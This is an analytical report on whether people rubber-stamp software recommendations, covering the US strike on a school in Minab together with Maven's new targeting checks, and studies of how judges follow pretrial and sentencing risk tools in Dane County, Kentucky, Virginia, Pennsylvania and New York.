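Human Rights Watch explains that the laws of war require an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Just Security finds it difficult to reconcile the strike with this duty. The building was fixed in place, its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite imagery, and the data was years out of date. A failure to verify would be a separate violation from attacking a civilian building.

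The number of missiles may matter too. The UN mission counted two, while Just Security describes three impacts. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the next missile hit that room. If officers had programmed all the missiles in advance, a single approval covered them all, and nobody had an occasion to reconsider. It is still unclear whether anyone knew the result of the first impact.

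The two legal assessments differ on whether the attack was a war crime. EconoTimes reports that the UN mission saw reasonable grounds to treat it as one because it was directed at a civilian object. Just Security had concluded in March that a mistake caused by stale data, in which nobody appeared to know that the building was a school, fell well short of the intent required by the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. It considered dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, because a prosecutor would only need to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and culpably failed to perform it.

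Before CNN reported the warnings, Just Security had said that command responsibility was unlikely to apply unless someone had specifically warned commanders of the misclassification. CNN describes more general warnings about the age of the intelligence, and there is no report that anyone told a commander about a school. These warnings weaken a defence of ignorance but do not prove that commanders knew of the misclassification. In November, the law professors Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) began a further examination of whether the strike violated the laws of war in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

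### The unpublished investigation

Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site. A preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

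An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a first version in April, which Central Command then held on to. Cohen reports that by early July the military also had not begun the detailed third stage of its usual damage assessment, although analysts almost always carry it out soon after a notable strike. One US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage, and that the delay came from a need to look further into failures that went back years. Another source said the Pentagon was "in damage control". President Trump said old intelligence or an American mistake might be to blame, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

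The secrecy limits public accountability and also makes it harder for reviewers to compensate for whichever check failed at Minab. Officers were still approving strikes on Iran while, according to Cohen's sources, only a handful of people could read the interviews with those involved in the school strike.

Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date, even though Representative Jason Crow had asked for one. There was no sign by early December that it had published the findings.

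### Central Command's changes

Central Command has since changed its procedures, in part by using more AI. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to the Maven platform, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. The military has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide.

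These changes fit the failure at Minab fairly well. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so a program that compared each target with public sources might have found it too. Some targeting experts had suggested the same approach to the Los Angeles Times, in which software would search services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. Such a check is valuable because it uses evidence from outside the DIA's database.

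It would be less useful for a site that had left few public traces. If displaced families had moved into an empty barracks the week before, the business listings would not include them, and a satellite image might show little. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases itself. If nobody acts on a flag by updating the entry, the wrong label will still be there when another officer builds a list.

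Whether the new checks restore human review depends on what people do when Maven finds nothing wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, that people catch half of the wrong ones when they check carefully, and that reviewers reject every wrong target the software flags:

| How the targets are checked | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|
| People check carefully, with no software check | 5 |
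| Software catches 8 of 10, and people check the rest carefully and independently | 1 |
| Software catches 8 of 10, and people approve whatever it does not flag | 2 |
| Software catches 4 of 10, and people approve whatever it does not flag | 6 |

Deferring to a good checking program can therefore be safer than relying on people alone. Fewer wrong targets get through in the third row than in the first, even though the approval of every unflagged target is nominal. But reviewers would need to know how good the program is, and the fourth row shows what could happen if they overestimate it. At Minab, some staff reportedly placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and they could make the same mistake when it doesn't flag a target.

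False alarms are another problem. If the software that catches 8 of the 10 wrong targets also flags 5 percent of the 990 correct ones, it produces about 58 flags, and only about one in seven is right. Officers under pressure might start to dismiss them, much as commanders reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings. More flags would not have saved the school if those commanders had bypassed them too. The requirement to refresh old targets may do more good than the software, provided that commanders cannot waive it when they are short of time.

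## How often judges follow risk scores at bail and sentencing

Judges often depart from recommendations based on risk scores. Critics often fear that judges will approve whatever the software recommends, as officers reportedly did with Lavender's lists. Courts are a better place than war zones to test this fear because they record both the recommendation and the decision, and in one American county researchers randomly assigned which cases came with a score. Most of the evidence concerns bail, and the sentencing evidence comes mainly from Virginia and Pennsylvania.

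### The trial in Dane County

In 2017 Dane County, Wisconsin, began using the PSA, the nine-factor tool described earlier, and let Harvard's Access to Justice Lab test it. At first hearings there, court commissioners do the work of judges and choose mainly between a signature bond, which releases defendants on a written promise to return, and cash bail, which keeps them in jail until someone deposits the money. A local matrix turns the PSA scores into a recommendation for one or the other.

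*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a clerk numbered each case as it arrived. If the number was even, the commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history used to produce them. In odd-numbered cases, staff calculated the scores but did not give them to the commissioner. The trial ran until the end of 2019, and the most detailed analyses cover 1,891 first arrests from its first twelve months.

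Because staff scored every case, the researchers know what the tool would have recommended to commissioners who never saw its advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give the counts:

| | No score shown (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and commissioner both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Tool and commissioner both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
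| Tool recommended cash bail, commissioner chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, commissioner chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

By the trial's own counts, decisions matched the recommendation 75.5 percent of the time when the commissioner saw it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, but that is the match rate for cases where the commissioner did not see the recommendation.

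### Why a 70 percent match is not 70 percent deference

Commissioners who never saw the score still made the decision the tool would have recommended in seven of ten cases, and deference cannot explain that agreement. Because the tool recommended signature bonds in most cases and the commissioners usually chose them, the two would have matched about 57 percent of the time by chance. The rest of the agreement presumably arose because, as noted earlier, judges and tools use much of the same evidence.

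The effect of showing the score is therefore the difference between the two columns, 5.6 percentage points. One way to picture its size is to suppose that commissioners deferred outright in some share q of cases and otherwise decided as they would have without the score. The match rate would then be

q + (1 − q) × 69.9%.

For this to equal 75.5 percent, q must be about 19 percent. It could plausibly be between about 6 and 32 percent, allowing for chance in the 5.6-point gap.

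That 19 percent does not measure how many approvals were nominal, because the printout also listed the defendant's criminal history. A commissioner who set cash bail after seeing a missed hearing there may have been weighing evidence rather than obeying a recommendation. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, add that the prosecutor and defence lawyer had the printout too, so their arguments may account for some of the effect. The figure could also be too low, because the same commissioners heard both sets of cases. If they learned from the printouts to weigh cases as the tool does, their decisions without a score would have moved towards its recommendations as well. Imai and colleagues checked whether earlier cases influenced later ones and found no sign of it.

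The scores did change some decisions. The final report by Danser and colleagues, which covers all 30 months, compares defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest. Of these defendants, 58 percent received a signature bond when the commissioner had no printout, compared with 45 percent when the commissioner had one, and most of the shift was to cash bail of $500 or less. An earlier report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), found that the type and amount of bail varied less when commissioners had the printout.

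The score changed commissioners' decisions without changing the total number of signature bonds. In the first year's data, they granted 705 with the score and 705 without it. With the score, they were more likely to set cash bail when the tool recommended it and more likely to grant a signature bond when the tool recommended that, and the two changes cancelled out. Imai and colleagues also saw some signs that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and harsher for high-risk men.

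### Whether the scores improved decisions

Here a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither without it. Nobody can count the false positives directly, because nobody can observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this problem by using the random assignment, which should give both groups the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If more of those people get signature bonds in one group, fewer of them face cash bail there. The unknown total cancels out of the comparison, so the researchers can estimate the difference in mistakes between the groups without knowing how many mistakes either group contains.

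In the first-year data, 22.4 percent of defendants in cases without the score received a signature bond and went on to new criminal activity, and 52.4 percent received one and did not. With the score, the figures were 21.3 and 53.1 percent. False negatives fell by about one percentage point and false positives by a little less, so total mistakes fell by just under two points. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. A simple calculation from the same counts gives a range from about 9 points fewer mistakes to 5.5 points more, so the first-year data cannot rule out moderate benefit or moderate harm from the scores.

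The full trial also found no benefit. New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent without it, and Danser and colleagues found no significant change in missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. They think this is probably because the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly in Dane County and because bail itself changed few people's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a stricter one, so even a perfect recommendation could have made little difference to the other 95 percent if judges had followed it.

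The lack of better outcomes is therefore weak evidence about whether commissioners deferred to the tool. Crime figures might have barely changed even if commissioners had adopted every recommendation without reading it. But more defendants would have faced cash bail, since the tool recommended it in 36 percent of cases and commissioners working without the score chose it in 25 percent. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that following the tool alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioners' decisions did.

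### Three to seven minutes a case

The commissioners departed from about a quarter of the recommendations they saw, even though hearings were short. Greiner and colleagues watched five sessions, three of them from a seat beside the commissioner. A typical hearing lasted three to seven minutes, and a session covered roughly 20 to 40 people in 90 to 150 minutes. These hearings were much longer than the twenty seconds that one officer described in Gaza, but short for a decision that can send someone to jail until trial. The rate of departure suggests that haste alone does not make reviewers approve nearly every recommendation.

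Although the commissioners had just a few minutes, they had information that did not come from the software. In most cases they had read the charges and a sworn police statement before the hearing. They then heard from both lawyers and could look up court records on a computer. Nobody has tested whether commissioners agreed with the score more often in shorter hearings, so time may still matter somewhat.

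A judge who overrides the software may be approving someone else's proposal. Greiner and colleagues observed that the commissioner would ordinarily order a signature bond when the prosecutor accepted one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. They also describe an experiment in which a simple two-factor rule best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. A commissioner who rejects a recommendation for cash bail because the prosecutor has not asked for it is acting independently of the score, but may not have formed their own view of the case.

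### Kentucky's law and its fading effect

Kentucky put more pressure on its judges than Dane County, which left its commissioners free to ignore the tool. Kentucky's 2011 law required a risk assessment in bail decisions and recommended release without money bail for defendants with low and moderate scores. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) summarises a study by the economist Megan Stevenson, who analysed more than 1.5 million Kentucky criminal cases from 2009 to 2016.

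Release rates rose sharply in 2011 and then immediately began to fall. In 2013 the state switched to the PSA, and its supreme court ordered judges to speed up the release of people with low and moderate scores. Release rates rose and fell again, and by 2015 they were lower than before the 2011 law. Stevenson found no meaningful change in arrests before trial, but defendants missed court more often. Release rates were much more likely to decline in cities than in rural areas.

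Judges who imposed cash bail despite a low or moderate score had to give written reasons, and some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger". At least one prosecutor opposed the approach and printed bumper stickers saying that catch and release "is for fish not felons". In 2017 the supreme court issued a rule to make the use of risk assessment more uniform and asked for regular reports on how judges were using it.

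Stevenson measured how many people judges released, not how many recommendations they followed. The types of cases may also have changed between 2009 and 2016, and Kentucky had no randomly chosen comparison group of cases without scores. But the rise and fall happened twice, which makes an unrelated cause less likely. Kentucky's judges seem to have gone back to their old habits over the years, whereas complacency would have led them to rely on the tool more.

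New Jersey is the main counterexample. After it adopted the PSA statewide, the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell from almost 9,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018. Garrett and Monahan suggest that its judges work within a more structured set of recommendations. That may partly explain the drop, but New Jersey moved away from money bail at the same time, which could have lowered that number substantially even if no judge had looked at a score.

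### How much judges differ

A statewide average can combine judges who rarely follow the tool with others who nearly always do. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, written for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) looked at cases in which a tool recommended release. Fifteen percent of judges followed that recommendation less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time. Judges often departed from the tool because they gave more weight to criminal history or the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, area and previous job also helped predict how often they followed it, but half of the variation between judges remained unexplained.

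The judges at the top of this range are the ones to examine for rubber-stamping, but a high rate does not prove it. The tool recommended release in all these cases, so a lenient judge who never looked at the report would match its recommendation almost every time.

Anwar and colleagues also report that judges with high follow rates released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low ones, yet reoffending did not differ between the defendants who came before the two groups. This is a reason to want some judges to follow the tool more, and it means the main failure RAND found was too little use of the recommendations rather than too much.

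Judges have departed from recommendations even more often in some places. Garrett and Monahan report that a federal court found judges in Harris County, Texas, rejected up to 66 percent of the pretrial office's recommendations for release. They also cite a newspaper's account of more than 1,500 cases in Chicago, where judges went against a new risk tool 85 percent of the time. These figures rule out routine approval, but they cannot show how much the advice influenced judges, because neither comes with a figure for how often judges who received no recommendation made the decision it would have called for.

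### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia was the first state to make risk assessment a formal part of sentencing. It abolished parole in 1994, and to keep its prisons from overflowing, the legislature asked for a way to divert the lowest-risk quarter of drug and property offenders who would otherwise be locked up. Courts across the state have used the resulting tool since 2002. It adds up points for age, sex and criminal record. If the total is below a cut-off, the tool recommends an alternative to the prison or jail term in the state's sentencing guidelines. Otherwise that term stands.

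The tool's forecasts contain useful information. In a 2012 check, 12 percent of low-risk drug offenders committed another felony that led to a conviction within three years, compared with 44 percent of higher-risk ones. Garrett and Monahan obtained the state's data for the 2016 fiscal year to find out what judges did with the recommendations:

| | Low risk (alternative recommended) | Higher risk (usual term stands) |
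|---|---|---|
| Judge imposed an alternative | 1,433 (42%) | 941 (23%) |
| Judge did not | 1,963 (58%) | 3,079 (77%) |

Judges rejected the recommendation for leniency more often than they accepted it. The tool's recommendation matched 61 percent of sentences, while about 52 percent would have matched if the judges' choices had been unrelated to it. Some of that gap must arise because the judges and the tool used the same evidence, such as the offender's criminal record. The data contain no good comparison group. About 1,000 other eligible offenders had no form in their sentencing record, and 40 percent of them received an alternative sentence, but their cases more often involved plea agreements.

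Judges varied widely, with one giving an alternative sentence to 7 percent of low-risk offenders and another to 85 percent. "Alternative" is a loose term, since nearly half of the low-risk offenders who received such a sentence went to a local jail instead of a state prison.

Stevenson and another economist, Jennifer Doleac, have made the most thorough study of how Virginia's judges responded, examining which offenders received sentences that departed from the tool's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, employment, marital status and race all predicted departures. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool implied, but black offenders received longer ones, which may reflect judges' bias.

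The departures for young offenders show why an override at sentencing is hard to interpret. Youth adds points to the score because young people reoffend more, but many judges regard youth as a reason to blame someone less. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, notes that the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, and that their departures prevented some of this. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old because young people are less blameworthy has made a real decision, but we can't tell from it whether the judge would notice a mistake in the score.

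The racial finding is more troubling, because a judge who follows the tool for white offenders but departs from it to punish black offenders more severely is exercising independent judgment in a harmful way. An early version of the study, which Garrett and Monahan describe, found that racial disparities had not grown overall but were larger in districts where judges relied more on the tool. Stevenson and Doleac also found no effect on reoffending.

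They then estimated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations for leniency. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The estimate assumes that the people judges imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as people with the same score whom they released. If judges noticed signs of danger that the tool ignored, the rise in reoffending would be larger.

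The tool's influence on sentences also shrank over time. Like Kentucky's experience, this is evidence against the idea that judges gradually stop thinking for themselves once they have software. Poor training may be one reason for the decline. Garrett and Monahan found that only two of the 26 slides in a presentation for new judges covered the tool.

### What Virginia's judges say

Garrett and Monahan also surveyed all 161 judges of the state's felony courts in late 2017, and 85 replied. Eight in ten thought sentences for drug and property crimes should take account of the risk of reoffending, and as many said they knew the tool well. About half always or almost always considered its result, and another third usually did. In judging risk, about half said they relied equally on the tool and their own experience, and a third relied mainly on their experience. One judge reported giving the forms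 very little attention and compared using them to going to psychics.

These answers suggest that most judges look at the score, and that the 58 percent rejection rate did not result from judges overlooking the recommendation. But self-reports are weak evidence, because a judge who defers to a score may believe it was only one consideration, and judges with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

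Many rejections may have had little to do with risk. Seven in ten judges rated local alternatives, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate, and one said that it took thirteen weeks to get a first appointment with the local mental health service. Three-quarters said that more programmes would change how they sentenced. Court data support this, since judges in districts with more treatment available imposed more sentences without jail. A judge who sends a low-risk offender to jail because the county has no treatment centre has overridden the tool but had little choice, so neither the software nor the judge controls the outcome.

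Judges in the survey also answered questions about a rule that would require them to give written reasons for refusing a low-risk offender an alternative sentence. Six in ten expected the rule to increase the use of alternatives, and two-thirds opposed it, with several complaining about the extra paperwork.

### Pennsylvania's unread recommendations

Many judges in Pennsylvania did not know that the state's risk tool produced a recommendation. The tool, introduced in July 2020, scores offenders from 0 to 18 on their risk of another conviction. After years of public protest, its designers had decided not to show judges the score. For low-risk and high-risk offenders, the sentencing form shows only the words "Additional Information", a hint that the judge should order a background report before sentencing. For everyone else it shows "NA".

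Pruss, then at the University of Pittsburgh, interviewed 15 judges in five counties. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it changing their decision to order a report. Others could not say where on the form the recommendation appeared. One judge did not believe that such a tool was in use and telephoned a supervisor during the interview. The judges mostly found it useless because they had settled habits about ordering reports and, in the largest counties, the reports told them little they could not learn by asking the defendant. One said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot", and about half worried that risk tools ignore a defendant's humanity.

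The sample is small, and only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk. Pruss also discloses taking part in campaigns against such technology. But judges interested in the tool were probably more likely to agree, so judges as a whole may use it even less. The state sentencing commission's own data are consistent with the interviews, as judges ordered reports no more often after the tool was introduced than before.

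Pennsylvania is an extreme example of why match rates mislead. Some judges there order a report in every case that goes to trial, so in those cases they comply with every "Additional Information" notice without having read one. Their follow rate in those cases, calculated from court records, would be 100 percent.

The tool only recommends finding out more, in two vague words on a crowded form, so it is a poor test of whether judges resist software that recommends a specific sentence. Virginia's tool goes further but still recommends only a category of punishment. If a program recommended, say, 30 months, research on anchoring suggests that judges' sentences could move towards that number even if they rarely adopted it exactly.

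### The 2026 review and its limits

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the Dane County trial, Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia, laboratory experiments and several earlier reviews. They conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much or use them as a shortcut. They think the decline in Virginia should ease concerns about automation bias, but they call for more studies that follow judges over time.

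The conclusion about over-reliance fits the court evidence well. Commissioners in Dane County rejected a quarter of the recommendations they saw, Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the recommendations for leniency, and Pennsylvania's judges mostly ignored theirs. The description of the tools' effects as "modest" is less certain. The review cites a 2019 analysis that pooled 22 studies and found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 percent. That would lower an incarceration rate of 50 percent to about 39 percent, which is not a small change. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the only randomised trial found a much smaller reduction.

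Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature exhaustively, and they acknowledge that their selection may have affected the result. The good studies are nearly all American and cover only a handful of tools, most of them simple points systems. None of the studies tests a language model that writes a persuasive case for a particular sentence.

Frequent overrides also do not by themselves show how well judges catch errors. To measure that in court, researchers would need to compare the printouts with corrected records and see which errors the judge had noticed, and none of these studies did so.

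The risk tools are weak predictors, which also limits the comparison with targeting. In Dane County, defendants with high risk scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores, so a commissioner who trusted the scores would soon have seen reasons to stop. People tend to check software less when it is usually right, and judges have not yet had a risk tool that accurate.

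## Which recommendations judges reject, and whether their overrides help

Judges who frequently override a tool may do so much more for some kinds of case or groups of people than for others. This selective use can lead to unequal outcomes even when the tool takes no account of race.

Suppose two groups each contain 100 defendants with identical scores, and the tool recommends release for all 200. The judge releases 70 from the first group and 55 from the second. Members of the second group are then 50% more likely to stay in jail (45 people compared with 30), although the tool treated both groups alike. If the judge would have released 50 and 45 without the tool, both groups benefited from it, but the gap between them grew from 5 people to 15.

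This gap can arise even if no individual judge treats the groups differently. Suppose one judge follows 75 percent of release recommendations and another follows 50 percent, regardless of the defendant's group. If the lenient judge sees 80 of the 100 defendants in the first group and 20 of the 100 in the second, and the strict judge sees the rest, the totals are again 70 and 55. The gap also doesn't prove that the overrides were mistakes, since the second group might include more people who had threatened a witness, which the score leaves out.

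### Kentucky's recommendation as cover for judges

In June 2011, a Kentucky law added a recommendation to a risk tool that judges already used, which makes the state a good place to study the effect of a recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) examined about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Both before and after the law, pretrial officers could tell judges a defendant's risk level by phone. The law added a recommendation of release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, only for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants therefore serve as the comparison group.

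The rate of lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent, but it did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously been free to ignore, so some judges may have been responding to a score they had not used before.

To separate the two effects, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk. The recommendation is the same on both sides of this line, so a jump in lenient bail there should come from the risk label. The jump was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants near the line between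 moderate and high risk, an increase of 30 to 40 percent on a base of 16 percent.

Another check used people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low-risk, but their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. The study's main weakness is that it has less than three months of data from before the law, which makes the earlier estimates imprecise.

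Albright thinks the recommendation worked by protecting judges from blame. In a simple model of this, a judge sets money bail when

p × B > q × D.

Here p is the chance that the defendant will miss court or face a new arrest after lenient bail, and B is how bad the blame would be for the judge. The chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail is q, and D is how bad jailing someone is for the judge. Suppose p is 20 percent, B is 10, q is 50 percent and D is 3. The left side, pB, is 2 and the right side, qD, is 1.5, so the judge sets money bail. Now suppose a recommendation to release leaves the forecast unchanged but lowers B to 7, because the legislature would share the blame. The left side falls to 1.4, and the judge chooses lenient bail.

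If judges used recommendations only to learn about risk, this one should have had little effect on those who already knew the risk level. The rise in lenient bail therefore fits the blame explanation, but it would also fit if judges read the law as stating how much risk the state was willing to accept. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal, such as New York judges routinely saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

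Judicial elections provide better evidence that public pressure matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' behavior before trial changed little. Since an approaching election gives a judge no information about the defendant, these judges can't simply have been agreeing with the recommendations on their merits.

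Being able to point to a recommendation can free a judge to order release when she believes it is right but fears the headlines. It also protects her when she follows a bad recommendation, which weakens her reason to look for mistakes.

### Unequal departures in Kentucky

An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), found that black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. Overall, according to Albright's slides on the study, 91.5 percent of black defendants and 94.8 percent of white defendants would have received lenient bail if the recommendations had been binding, a gap of 3.3 points. After the law, 36.7 percent of black defendants and 46 percent of white defendants actually received it, a gap of 9.3 points.

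The unequal benefit came mainly from differences between judges, as in the example of the lenient and the strict judge. When the black share of a judge's defendants was 10 points higher, the judge's response to the recommendation was 3.8 points smaller, compared with an average effect of 15 points. Albright suggests that a recommendation offers less political cover in racially mixed places, but calls the evidence only suggestive. The race results also rest on older estimates and do not appear in the 2025 version of the paper.

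More lenient bail does not necessarily mean fewer people in jail, because some defendants can pay money bail. A brief by the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the tools. Albright's data end in mid-2013, before Kentucky's release rates fell below their earlier level.

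### Release recommendations in New York City

New York City's tool estimates whether people will return to court, and its main recommendation is release on recognizance (release on a promise to come back). *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023.

| Most serious charge | Tool recommended release | Judges released when the tool recommended it | Judges did not when the tool advised against it |
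|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 75% |

In felony cases, judges' decisions matched the harsh recommendations far more often than the lenient ones. But judges denied this kind of release in three-quarters of all violent felony cases, so the pattern doesn't prove that they deferred to the harsh recommendations. Goh and colleagues warn that they cannot tell how often judges considered the tool.

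In violent felony cases, the tool recommended release at almost the same rate for black (78 percent), Hispanic (78 percent) and white (77 percent) defendants. When it recommended release, judges released 26 percent of the black defendants, 32 percent of the Hispanic defendants and 43 percent of the white defendants. They set bail or ordered detention for 44 percent of the black defendants, 39 percent of the Hispanic defendants and 29 percent of the white defendants. Most of the others got supervised release, at similar rates for each group.

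Adjusting for charges, criminal history, housing and other factors narrows the gap between black and white defendants from 17 points to 9 for release, and from 15 points to 6 for bail. Goh and colleagues think judges give too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the tool's score already includes. For example, an old warrant lowers a defendant's score, so if the tool still recommends release and the judge refuses because of the warrant, the warrant has counted twice. A judge who does this to everyone will still treat two groups unequally if one has more old warrants than the other.

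The remaining 9 points could reflect bias or facts missing from the data. The data included only broad charge categories, one of which combined robbery with sex offences, homicide and kidnapping. Goh and colleagues object that the departures produce unequal results among people about equally likely to return to court, but they do not conclude that judges are openly biased.

Judges were especially reluctant to release people charged with firearms and other weapons offences. They followed the recommendation to release in 11 percent of these violent felony cases, compared with 48 percent for assault. New York law bases bail on whether the defendant will return to court and does not let judges detain people as a danger to the public. An earlier study that Goh and colleagues cite found that people charged with felony weapons offences were more likely than others to return to court. If that is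 right, judges overrode the tool most often in cases where they had little legal reason to.

### What a detained defendant would have done

Among people whom the New York tool had recommended for release and who were free before trial, 90 percent attended every court date. For those charged with violent felonies, the figure was 92 percent. These figures don't directly show how often the people who stayed in jail would have attended. If judges were good at spotting who would flee, the detained defendants might have missed court much more often.

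The outcome is known only for the people a judge released, and the judge did not choose them at random. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants, and a judge releases 70, of whom 7 miss court. Any number of the 30 she detained might also have missed court, so following every recommendation could have led to anywhere from 7 to 37 missed appearances. Researchers cannot tell from these outcomes how many missed appearances her overrides prevented, or how many people she detained who would have appeared.

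When a court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, researchers can narrow this range. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, so lenient judges' cases provide evidence about the people strict judges detained. Suppose one judge releases 70 percent of defendants with the same low scores, and 10 percent of those released miss court. A second judge releases 80 percent and 11 percent miss court, and a third releases 90 percent and 12 percent miss court. If the pattern continues, a judge who released everyone would see 13 percent miss court.

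Out of 100 such defendants, 13 would therefore miss court. The strict judge released 7 of those 13, so 6 of the 30 people she detained would have missed court and 24 would have appeared, though nobody can say which 24. The estimate also assumes that the pattern continues beyond the most lenient judge's release rate, which is a safer assumption when some judges release nearly everyone.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm

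*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines what human discretion adds to bail decisions by estimating what would happen without it. According to Albright's summary, leaving these decisions to a predictive algorithm could reduce jail populations by 42 percent with no change in crime.

This is a simulated gain from replacing the judges with a program. The judges, who worked in New York City, already received release recommendations based on a simple points checklist. The result suggests that decisions could be much better, but it doesn't show whether judges do better or worse than a tool when they override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the best-known test of that, and it studied bail in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool was a simple points system, but it forecast nearly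 as well as a more complex program like Kleinberg's.

The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study. The tool still influenced their decisions, since release rates fell sharply at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detain.

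Angelova and colleagues had to separate a judge's skill from her strictness. A judge who jails more people will usually see less misconduct, meaning missed hearings and new arrests, even if she is bad at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 80 with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. Suppose 14 of the judge's 80 would commit misconduct (17.5 percent), compared with 12 of the algorithm's 80 (15 percent). The judge's choices would then have raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

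The algorithm's 80 would include some people whom the judge had detained, so the comparison runs into the selective labels problem. The city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and the researchers used this to estimate the missing outcomes, as described above. Without random assignment, they could have concluded only that between 0 and 98 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

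Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better in both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among people released by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues report the same split between judges in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

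The judges' apparent lack of skill does not seem to come from pursuing something other than low misconduct. The law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge might still care much more about violence than about missed hearings, and so look unskilled on a measure that combines them, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only new violent crimes. Angelova and colleagues say the same comparison would be difficult at sentencing, where judges have other aims, so their result is not evidence that overrides there do harm.

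### What the better judges use

The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for people with similar scores and records. They also had similar demographics, politics and years of experience. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which was the one notable difference in background.

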